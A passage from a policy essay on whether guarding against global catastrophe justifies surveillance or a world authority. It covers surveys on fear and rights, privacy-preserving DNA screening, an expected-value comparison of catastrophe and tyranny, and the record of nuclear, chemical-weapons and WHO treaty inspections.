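Alsan and colleagues also tested whether fear changes people's willingness to give up rights. In the longer survey, they showed a random half of participants outside China how quickly the virus could spread and overwhelm hospitals, which made those participants more worried. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in worry made people 16 percentage points more likely to say they would sacrifice their own rights, and 22 points more likely to ask for a link to a contact-tracing app. A rise of that size is roughly the gap between an average person and someone more worried than five in six others. In the weekly survey, they used changes in local death rates instead of the experiment, and estimated that the same rise in worry increased willingness to sacrifice rights by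 about 10 points.

In *trading liberty for security*, Vermeule writes that such fear can be useful because it may lead governments to respond to new evidence they would otherwise ignore. But opinion can also move the other way. In *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, the same researchers surveyed 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Those who were told how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus became less willing to sacrifice rights.

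The 77 per cent figure probably overstates how much people would accept. The question assumed that giving up rights would protect society, which is often disputed. When people were asked about particular policies in the longer survey, on average they would support tracking everyone's phones only if it saved at least 55 of every 100 people who would otherwise die. They may not have meant these numbers literally, because they wanted 43 lives saved even for a government recommendation to stay at home. The online samples included too few very poor people, although correcting for this barely changed the results. But in a separate test, people's answers matched their choices about whether to have the researchers donate $1,000 to civil-liberties groups or promote petitions against lockdowns.

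These surveys measured what people would accept from their own governments for a limited time, during a disaster they could see. They are weak evidence that people would accept permanent surveillance, or an international authority, to prevent a disaster that has not happened.

### Checking for one thing without seeing the rest

Technology may make some of these choices less painful. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) describes tools that let people share one precise piece of information while keeping the rest private. Similarly, a dog that sniffs luggage for explosives lets police learn whether a suitcase may contain a bomb without seeing its other contents. The paper presents such tools as a way to reduce the trade-off between privacy and performance, though not as complete solutions.

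DNA screening is an example. Customers who order synthetic DNA may not want strangers to see their unpublished designs, and biosecurity experts do not want to publish a list of the most dangerous sequences. A free system called SecureDNA addresses both problems. The manufacturer's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each one before sending it out. Outside computers turn the pieces into codes, using a secret key that no single computer holds, and compare them with the codes of dangerous sequences. The manufacturer learns whether anything matches, but the people who run the system cannot read the order.

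In the example of the three policies, checking DNA orders exposed 990,000 buyers to the state. If only one buyer in 1,000 triggered a match, officials would need to look at about 990 people. Including the laboratory workers, the state would monitor about 11,000 people instead of a million, and the risk would still be 0.2 per cent. Halving the risk would then require people to give up far less liberty.

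The system can recognise only known dangers and the variants its designers have anticipated. An attacker can also avoid it by going to a company that does not screen or by using his own DNA-making machine. A buyer whose order matches loses some privacy even if she is working on a vaccine. Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list. Because the list is secret, customers cannot easily tell whether a government has added something that threatens its own interests but not public safety. Independent auditors could check for this, but people would then have to trust the auditors.

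DNA screening works because a computer can compare one sequence with another. A private test for a dangerous plan would be much harder to build, because the plan may look like ordinary behaviour until someone sees all of it.

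## Comparing the risk of catastrophe with the risk of lasting tyranny

Nobody can yet check for dangerous plans without invading people's privacy, so stopping those plans might require an authority with wide powers to search and compel. People would have to decide whether the catastrophe this authority might prevent is a greater danger than the chance that it could become a lasting tyranny, meaning oppressive rule that its subjects can neither remove nor escape.

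The comparison fits into one line. A new authority is worth having if

r × c × C > t × T + k.

Here c is the chance of a catastrophe without the authority, r is the share of that chance the authority would remove, and C is the loss in a catastrophe. t is how much the authority raises the chance of lasting tyranny, T is the loss under tyranny, and k is the loss of everyday freedom under the authority even if it never becomes tyrannical.

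Suppose the chance of catastrophe over the next century is 10 per cent, the authority would halve it, and tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe. Leaving out k, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.1 × C, or 5 per cent of C, and the expected harm from tyranny is t × 0.5 × C. The authority is then worth having only if t is below 10 per cent.

### Which disagreements matter

The table changes one input at a time.

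| Change to the example | Authority worth having if t is below |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The chance of catastrophe is 1% | 1% |
| The authority removes a tenth of the risk | 2% |
| Tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe | 5% |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe | 2.5% |
| Lost everyday freedom costs 4% of C | 2% |
| Lost everyday freedom costs 5% of C | Never worth having |

How bad tyranny is compared with catastrophe depends largely on which catastrophe people have in mind. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths. If each victim lost 40 years, that would be 48 billion years of life. A tyranny that ruled 8 billion people for 1,000 years and made each year of their lives a tenth less worth living would cause a loss equivalent to 800 billion years, about 17 times as much. The authority would then be worth having only if t were below 0.3 per cent.

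The result is reversed if the catastrophe is extinction. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, as Huemer supposed, extinction would mean the loss of 8,000 trillion years of life, 10,000 times the loss from the tyranny. Halving the risk of extinction would then justify accepting even the certainty of 1,000 years of tyranny. This assumes that the tyranny ends. If it lasted as long as humanity and made life worthless, the limit on t would fall back to 5 per cent.

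Everyday freedom is also hard to leave out of the comparison when humanity could survive the catastrophe. The benefit is then 5 per cent of 48 billion years of life, or 2.4 billion years. Over a century, 8 billion people live a total of 800 billion years, so neck cameras would cancel the whole benefit if they made everyone's life just 0.3 per cent worse, which is about the same as losing one day a year. A loss of that size hardly matters when compared with extinction.

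### Why Caplan thinks a world tyranny could last

Somin cites Bryan Caplan on the danger of a permanent dictatorship, which Caplan tried to estimate in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Totalitarian regimes try to remake human behaviour through terror and control of almost everything, and Caplan asks why the main ones were so short-lived.

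Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years, and only military defeat ended it. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He denies that economic failure forced them to change, because both regimes were very secure while starving millions of people. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms grew until the Soviet Union fell apart.

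Caplan thinks leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, as North Korea does, but it then falls behind, and foreign powers may eventually be able to remove it at little risk. A world regime would have no freer neighbours, so it could stagnate without anyone overtaking it.

Caplan does not expect better surveillance to make such a regime last much longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the main danger to it came from sceptics inside the party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics out.

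The historical evidence for all this is thin. Caplan himself treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one data point. A world regime could also split, with no foreign enemy to keep its generals from fighting each other. However, Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have lasted much better than totalitarian ones. A world authority might therefore settle into a milder but more durable oppression.

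Caplan gives the following chances that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Everything he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
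| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The gap between the last two figures suggests that t for a world government is about 25 percentage points, well above the limit of 10 per cent in the first example. But that example covered one century, and Caplan's estimates cover ten. A 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in every century adds up to about 65 per cent over 1,000 years. If the authority halved that total, it would be worth having as long as t was below 65 per cent, and 25 is well below that. If tyranny were twice as bad as the catastrophe, the limit would fall to about 16 per cent and the authority would not be worth having. Caplan suggests that eternal totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

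The 25 points are also not purely the effect of creating a world government, because a tyrant could create a single country by conquering the rest. Caplan thinks this is unlikely and expects any world government to begin democratically. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might prevent a totalitarian one from arising, which would make t negative. Caplan replied that if the democratic government went wrong, there would be no free countries left to act as a safety valve.

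His figures are a much weaker objection to a body that leaves countries independent. Suppose a world government would halve the 10 per cent risk of catastrophe but add 10 percentage points to the chance of tyranny, while an inspectorate would remove only a fifth of the risk but add half a point. If tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe, whose harm is C, the world government gains 5 per cent of C and loses the same amount. The inspectorate gains 2 per cent and loses 0.25 per cent, a net gain of 1.75 per cent, although it prevents fewer catastrophes. An authority therefore has to be better than the alternatives as well as better than having no authority.

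Caplan is less worried about catastrophe than most people who write about it. On Econlib (2008), he wrote that among the dangers in the book only nuclear war gave him pause. He thinks history shows that inaction is underrated, because many countries that did nothing about poverty gradually grew rich, while some that waged total war on it starved. The analogy is weak, because a country can try again after a failed poverty policy, which would be impossible after extinction. Caplan does accept that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action.

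### States as a source of catastrophe

Some of Bostrom's critics argue that a world state would be a main source of the danger it was supposed to prevent. By the estimates Caplan uses, Maoist China killed 65 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and the Soviet Union 20 million. A state meant to protect humanity would first have to stay in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent and to block inventions, even useful ones, that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want the most powerful weapons for itself, and it might have to fight rebels, as Einstein accepted.

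These critics add that a government able to solve a problem may not be willing to. National governments could stop subsidising fossil fuels, but many continue because the people who benefit are well organised. A world state might neglect pandemics for a similar reason.

If the critics are right, r is smaller than it looks and could be negative. Suppose an authority removes 5 points of a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe by policing private laboratories but adds 3 points through its own weapons programme. The net reduction is 2 points, a fifth of the risk, so the limit on t falls from 10 to 4 per cent. If the programme added 6 points, the authority would make catastrophe more likely and could not be justified even if it carried no risk of tyranny.

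Caplan gives another reason to expect a low r from a tyranny. Its subjects are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Stalin built nuclear weapons remarkably fast, so a tyranny may deal well with the dangers it takes seriously.

The record of mass killing is a strong argument against giving any government unchecked power. It is a weaker argument against a world body, because sovereign states did the killing and people already live under sovereign states. A world body that inspected states' weapons laboratories might make those states less dangerous. States have also stopped far short of killing everyone. Even in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, which had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime, three-quarters of the population survived.

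The critics want fast, decentralised progress instead of a world state. They hope this progress will produce an antidote to each dangerous technology, but an antidote, like Buterin's defences, helps only if it is in place before an attack.

### Do emergency powers outlast emergencies?

No world authority of this kind exists, so the best available evidence on t is indirect. Governments often take extra powers in a crisis and promise to give them back. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) studied 850 emergencies in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* and found that a fair share of countries very quickly restored civil liberties and the quality of their institutions. Others took a long time, and some may never have fully recovered. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency.

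Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so a democracy that normally had a 4 per cent chance of eroding in a given year would have a 7 per cent chance under an emergency. An earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 per cent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Emergencies may also be a symptom of democratic decline as well as a cause, as the earlier edition's comparison to a fever suggests, because leaders who already want to weaken democracy may be the ones who declare them.

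Most governments gave up at least some of their powers as the COVID-19 pandemic went on. According to International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022), as many as 93 countries invoked a state of emergency in March 2020, but an average of 51 states of emergency were in force after 1 July. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* cites data in which the number of states with no violations of democratic standards, or only minor ones, rose from 48 in the second quarter of 2020 to 83 a year later. Courts and parliaments in many democracies forced governments to weaken their measures. Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, but held about twice as many on schedule.

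However, good institutions did not always keep governments within the law. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful states of emergency during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was stronger. Perhaps governments that normally obey strict rules were more likely to break one when acting in a hurry because they had more rules to follow.

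It is also unclear whether coercive power saved lives. According to *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, more democratic countries had fewer excess deaths. This correlation may reflect other differences between democracies and other countries, but it does not support the idea that giving governments a freer hand saves more lives.

This evidence is only partly reassuring about a world authority. In the pandemic, national governments faced courts, parliaments, voters and the example of other countries, and a world authority might face none of these. Lockdowns were also conspicuous and unpleasant, so people wanted them to end, and falling case numbers gave governments a natural point to stop. Surveillance against a virus that nobody has made yet would be less visible and would have no such point. But an international body without its own army would find it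 harder than a national government to keep its powers if its members refused to cooperate.

Constitutions are a poor model for ending emergency powers. *Permanent Emergency* argues that they focus far more on how emergencies are declared than on how they must end. An expiry date helps only if legislators are willing to let the powers lapse. The US Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

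### Response risk, and who should judge it

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that an attempt to reduce one risk will create or worsen another. Climate scientists already assess response risk alongside the hazard itself and people's exposure and vulnerability, but Cremer and Kemp think research on existential risk has mostly neglected it. They also warn that fear of extinction is a perfect excuse for what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to strengthen their own authority.

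Cremer and Kemp's main example is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war led the United States to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack, and to build up unprecedented military secrecy. They argue that this made the country less democratic without clearly making it safer. They also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

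Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on policies against existential risk, and a wider public to approve them. They argue that everyone should have a say in which risks to take, because everyone's future is at stake, and that diverse groups can reason better than small groups of experts who think alike. They also think voters are likely to reject extreme measures that might harm them, and note that democracies have prevented famines and are less likely to start wars.

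The case is strongest for T and k, because how bad it is to lose freedom depends on what people value, and experts on viruses have no special knowledge of that. It is weaker for c and r, which are questions of fact. A citizens' assembly could question scientists about how easily someone could engineer a virus, but its members could hardly work out the answer themselves. The nuclear example also counts partly against the case, because the country that gave one person control of its arsenal was a democracy.

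A public vote would not remove the risk of lasting tyranny, since frightened voters could approve an authority that later voters could not dismiss. Regular votes on whether to renew the authority would reduce this risk.

### Can a calculation settle the question?

Estimates of the inputs vary widely. Cremer and Kemp mention Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century and the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a one-in-two chance of collapse or extinction by 2100, while Caplan doubted that most such dangers threatened his own life more than air travel did. Suppose reasonable people put c between 1 and 20 per cent, r between a tenth and a half, and T between a tenth of C and twice C. The limit on t could then be as low as 0.05 per cent or as high as 100 per cent.

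Cremer and Kemp object that numbers like these make personal guesses and values look objective. Caplan replies to this sort of worry that someone who states probabilities at least lets others see which of two "serious" risks they think is greater, and has to revise the figures when new evidence arrives. Both points seem right. The formula can show what someone would have to believe to support a world authority, though it cannot settle whether to create one. Somebody who thinks that tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, and that the authority would raise the chance of tyranny by 5 percentage points, should support it only if it would cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 5 points.

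Very large values of C, like Huemer's, cause a different problem, because even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh every ordinary good. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers below some threshold of plausibility. But the result would depend on how people divide up the dangers. Ten risks of 0.1 per cent each might all fall below the threshold, even though they add up to about 1 per cent.

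#### Irreversible losses

Whether an irreversible loss should count extra depends partly on what people expect to learn. Suppose the risk of catastrophe this century is equally likely to be 20 per cent or zero, so it still averages 10 per cent. A permanent authority would halve the risk but add 8 percentage points to the chance of a tyranny half as bad as the catastrophe. If people create it now, on average they gain 5 per cent of C from the lower risk of catastrophe and lose 4 per cent from the higher risk of tyranny, for a net gain of 1 per cent.

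If they wait ten years and find out which risk is real, they need to create the authority only if the danger exists. By then they will have faced a tenth of the century's risk unprotected, so the authority gains them 9 per cent of C instead of 10. Subtracting the 4 per cent leaves 5, and since there is only an even chance that they will need the authority, waiting is worth 2.5 per cent of C on average. This is better than acting now, even without giving irreversible losses extra weight. The advantage disappears if people learn about the danger only when the catastrophe happens, or if the authority takes decades to build. If they could reliably dissolve the authority, they could create it now and dissolve it later if it proved unnecessary.

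Some people would still give a permanent loss extra weight, because nobody can correct it. This would strengthen the case against tyranny when the alternative is a disaster that humanity could recover from, but weaken it when the alternative is extinction, since even a very long tyranny might end.

#### Rights

The formula, like the trade-off graph, adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. Suppose that imprisoning 10,000 innocent people for life would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 1.2 billion by one in 100,000. That would save 12,000 lives on average, so imprisoning them is the better choice under the formula. Anyone who thinks rights limit what a government may do, as Nozick did, will say this is the wrong way to decide.

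One answer is to rule out certain policies first, such as imprisonment without trial, and apply the formula only to the rest. An authority would then have to pass the formula's test, but passing would not be enough to justify it. This still leaves Nozick's possible exception for a catastrophic moral horror. If the exception covers only likely catastrophes, people who put rights first also need an estimate of c.

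## What treaties on nuclear, chemical and pandemic risks have required

Governments have been making treaties against nuclear, chemical and pandemic dangers for decades, and so far these have required far less than neck cameras or a world police force. A few industries have had to let inspectors in, most people have noticed nothing, and the most powerful countries have kept ways to refuse.

### Nuclear weapons

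Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, Article IV confirms their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to share in other members' equipment and knowledge. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a government can lawfully build much of what it needs for a weapon before deciding whether to make one.

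Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna are supposed to notice if a government diverts nuclear material to weapons. Their ordinary checks, known as safeguards, work like an audit. A government reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare their results with the report, and leave cameras and seals behind so that they can tell later whether anyone has moved it. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency made nearly 3,000 on-site checks in 2025, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals. It has about 300 inspectors for the whole world, roughly the number that American consultants in 1946 expected a single enrichment plant to need.

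Countries with almost no nuclear material can sign a lighter version of the agreement. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that the original lighter version was a weakness in the system, and the agency has been helping states replace it.

A bigger weakness was that inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered its secret bomb programme. The IAEA could already use satellite pictures and environmental samples, but it needed new legal authority to see the rest of a country's nuclear industry, from mines to waste. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency this authority in each country that adopts it.

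The US State Department explained the American version of the Additional Protocol in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (Powell, 2002). A government that adopts the protocol must report its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories, its exports of specialised equipment and even research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, they may also ask to visit any other location. There they first take environmental samples, because traces of enriched uranium in the dust can reveal a hidden plant. If the samples do not settle the question, they may inspect the site visually and measure radiation.

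Private companies in the nuclear business have to supply much of this information. The US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons lists a full update every May and a report on exports every quarter (NNSA, 2020). The protocol also protects the companies. Inspectors are not allowed to check every declaration routinely, and they normally come during working hours. A host can ask for managed access, which lets staff cover or remove secrets unrelated to the inspection before inspectors come in. If an American owner refuses entry, the government needs a warrant. People who work outside the industry will probably never meet an inspector.

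The protocol is in force in more than 140 countries. It remains voluntary, and Brazil objects to making it the standard for all countries. Hiroshima for Peace quotes a draft conference text under which adopting the protocol is "the sovereign decision of any State", but complying with it is a legal obligation once a state has adopted it.

### North Korea leaves and Iran shuts inspectors out

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 December 1985. Its inspection agreement should have taken effect within 18 months but did so only in April 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspectors soon found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had undeclared plutonium. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites that seemed to store waste. North Korea refused,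 and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows any member to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice and state its reasons, but it doesn't need anyone else to accept them. North Korea gave notice, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors in exchange for new ones.

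That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In December North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993, according to Kerr's *North Korea Chronology*. In its official statement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, it said it was protecting its sovereignty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

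The inspectors had found the mismatch within a year of starting work, but the response failed. The IAEA first referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April 1993, but the Council did not impose sanctions until 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's nuclear test. China, which has a veto, had opposed sanctions, and an attack on the country could have led to a war that devastated Seoul. Stricter inspections would not have removed either obstacle.

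Iran is still a member but has stopped most inspections. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again from 28 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors have not returned to the damaged sites, do not know exactly where one enrichment plant is, and cannot account for about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock could supply

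441 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10 bombs

if Iran enriched it further.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say a country cannot suspend its inspection agreement on its own. Iran, Russia and China reply that inspections can fully resume only when the attacks and threats end, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The Russian news site The Insider (2026) reported that on 12 November a body of senior Iranian clerics urged the government to consider leaving the treaty.

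Iran has also asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Letting inspectors in can endanger a country, because an enemy can use a list of important buildings to choose targets. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Bombing can also make inspection harder. The strikes on Iran wrecked plants whose locations inspectors knew, but afterwards the inspectors lost track of the uranium.

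Despite these failures, nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and four of those (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) are outside the treaty. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries could rely on American protection and others could not afford a bomb.

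### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the great powers. It also opens a much larger part of private industry to inspectors than nuclear treaties do. Phosgene, for example, caused most of the deaths from gas in the First World War, but manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Governments could not ban it, so they agreed to monitor the plants that produce it in large quantities.

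The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how widely industry uses it. A country may keep no more than one tonne of nerve agents such as sarin and similar chemicals, and only for purposes such as medical research and protection. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must declare it, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes may receive inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspectors give five days' notice and normally stay no more than a day.

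The American Chemical Society describes these routine visits as cooperative. From April 1997 to June 2014, inspectors visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that members had declared. If they had chosen sites at random, a plant would have had about a 40 per cent chance of being visited at least once in those 17 years. Visits this infrequent place a light burden on business, but they would only weakly deter cheating if members had no other way to act on suspicion.

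#### The inspection nobody has requested

The convention therefore allows any member to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The accused state has no right to refuse. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request. The Council has 41 members, so blocking a request takes 31 votes within 12 hours. This is a far stronger power than the IAEA has, and on paper it applies equally to the United States and Syria.

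Managed access limits what inspectors may see. Staff may lock away papers, cover equipment and log off computers, or let inspectors see only a few rooms, which the inspectors pick at random. At an undeclared site, the host state must give as much access as it can, taking into account its "constitutional obligations" on property rights and searches. If it withholds any access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not cheating.

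The US Senate insisted on further protection before it approved the convention in 1997. If an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant from a judge. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. A chemical company in Ohio must therefore accept some interference, but no international official can enter its buildings without approval from the owner or an American court. On the non-domination view, this requirement matters at least as much as how often the inspectors come.

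These protections also give a violator time to hide evidence. Inspectors must announce a challenge inspection at least 12 hours before they land, and the host can then delay their entry to the site for up to 108 hours, or five days in all. Inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site for part of that time, and traces of nerve agent are difficult to remove completely, but documents and small containers are easier to hide.

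No state is publicly known to have demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so nobody knows how well the system would work. The OPCW held a trial run in the United States in the summer of 2001. In the convention's first five years, the US government repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the rules but never demanded an inspection. A government that demands one may have to reveal its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, that government may have helped to clear a state that is cheating, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return.

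Syria should have been the obvious case for a challenge inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but in April 2018 a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a building in Douma, killing about 43 people. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still called such a request "uncharted territory". Members relied on special investigation teams instead. In 2020 one team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time that staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

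The other members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty. Daily Times' *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia over chemical weapons* reports that Syria still refused a visa to one of the inspectors and had not fully accounted for its weapons. Inspectors had been working in the country for 11 years when rebels overthrew the government in December 2024. The OPCW then estimated that more than 100 sites might have been part of the chemical weapons programme.

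The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked much better with governments that intended to comply. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Most had belonged to the United States and Russia.

### Pandemics

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in their present form in 2005, require governments to be able to detect outbreaks. Governments must also report any event that might become an international emergency, and must do so within 24 hours of assessing it. The regulations allow no foreign inspections. The head of the WHO can declare an emergency and recommend measures such as screening travellers, but the regulations define these recommendations as "non-binding advice". If a government closes schools or requires vaccination, it does so under its own laws.

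In June 2024 the WHO's members agreed on amendments to the International Health Regulations. The amendments created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and set up a committee that can help countries that fall behind in carrying them out but cannot punish them.

The US government rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected that the amendments infringed American sovereignty, and the government said the changes would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. The text does not support this claim, since the WHO's recommendations are still only advice. But the fear had some basis in the negotiations, because early proposals would have deleted the word "non-binding" and had states promise to follow the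 recommendations. Governments dropped both proposals.

Two other complaints are more reasonable. One is that the amendments require every country to develop the ability to deal with "misinformation and disinformation", which a government could use as an excuse to silence its critics. The other is that states were bound by the amendments unless they rejected them within about ten months, so an inattentive parliament could find its country bound without ever having voted. But the United States was able to refuse with one letter, which is much easier than leaving a federation.

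Members adopted a separate WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. One clause states that nothing in it gives the WHO authority to change a country's laws or policies, or to require travel bans, vaccination or lockdowns. The agreement would place heavier duties on drug companies that choose to take part. In a pandemic, they would aim to provide the WHO with 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing, at least half of it as a donation. In return, they would get quick access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens.

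Governments have not finished the annex that is supposed to settle the details of this exchange. No country can sign or ratify the agreement until they do, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains, and it will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. After another round of talks in November 2026, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

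The main dispute is the one Indonesia raised over bird flu. Poorer countries want anyone who uses their samples to sign a binding contract first. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) describes this demand across the regional groups. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want people to be able to look up genetic sequences anonymously. Anonymous access would make it hard to tell which company owed vaccines to whom. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories should take part.

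Even a finished pandemic agreement would limit sovereignty less than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The United States lets foreign inspectors into its chemical plants, yet it rejected international health rules that provide for no inspections. The record suggests that these rules are, if anything, too weak. At the end of 2019 the WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases from a notice on a Chinese city's website, and China did not answer its questions until 3 January. In January 2020 the WHO advised against travel restrictions, but many governments imposed them anyway. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries stopped its flights within days, which gave other governments good reason to report their own outbreaks more slowly.

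None of these rules would help much with a government that will not secure its laboratories, as in the earlier example. The Pandemic Agreement calls for safer laboratories but leaves each country to check its own.

### What the powerful kept for themselves

The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept nuclear inspections. The United States volunteered to open all its nuclear plants except those it excludes for national security reasons, hoping to show other countries that inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. Powell wrote that this offer was critical to persuading Germany and Japan to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the exception covers any activity of "direct national security significance", and the United States has "sole discretion" to decide what that means. It told the Senate it would refuse to let inspectors take environmental samples at sites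 that make or used to make nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons has no right to exclude sites in this way, and inspectors there would want samples from any secret weapons site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no separate class for great powers, so the United States created exceptions in its own law. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention does not allow anyone to refuse a challenge inspection. The law also bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the OPCW. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

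In 2017 Russia used its veto in the Security Council to end a joint investigation into who was using chemical weapons in Syria. After the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent in 2020, Russia invited inspectors but set conditions that kept them from coming, according to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

These exceptions are partly defensible. Inspectors who learned how to build a warhead could spread the knowledge, and great powers would probably not have joined on any other terms. But the exceptions are widest where the most dangerous weapons are. They also make the treaties poor evidence that great powers will accept a world authority, since those powers accepted the rules partly because they could refuse to follow them.

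### Rare materials and common ones

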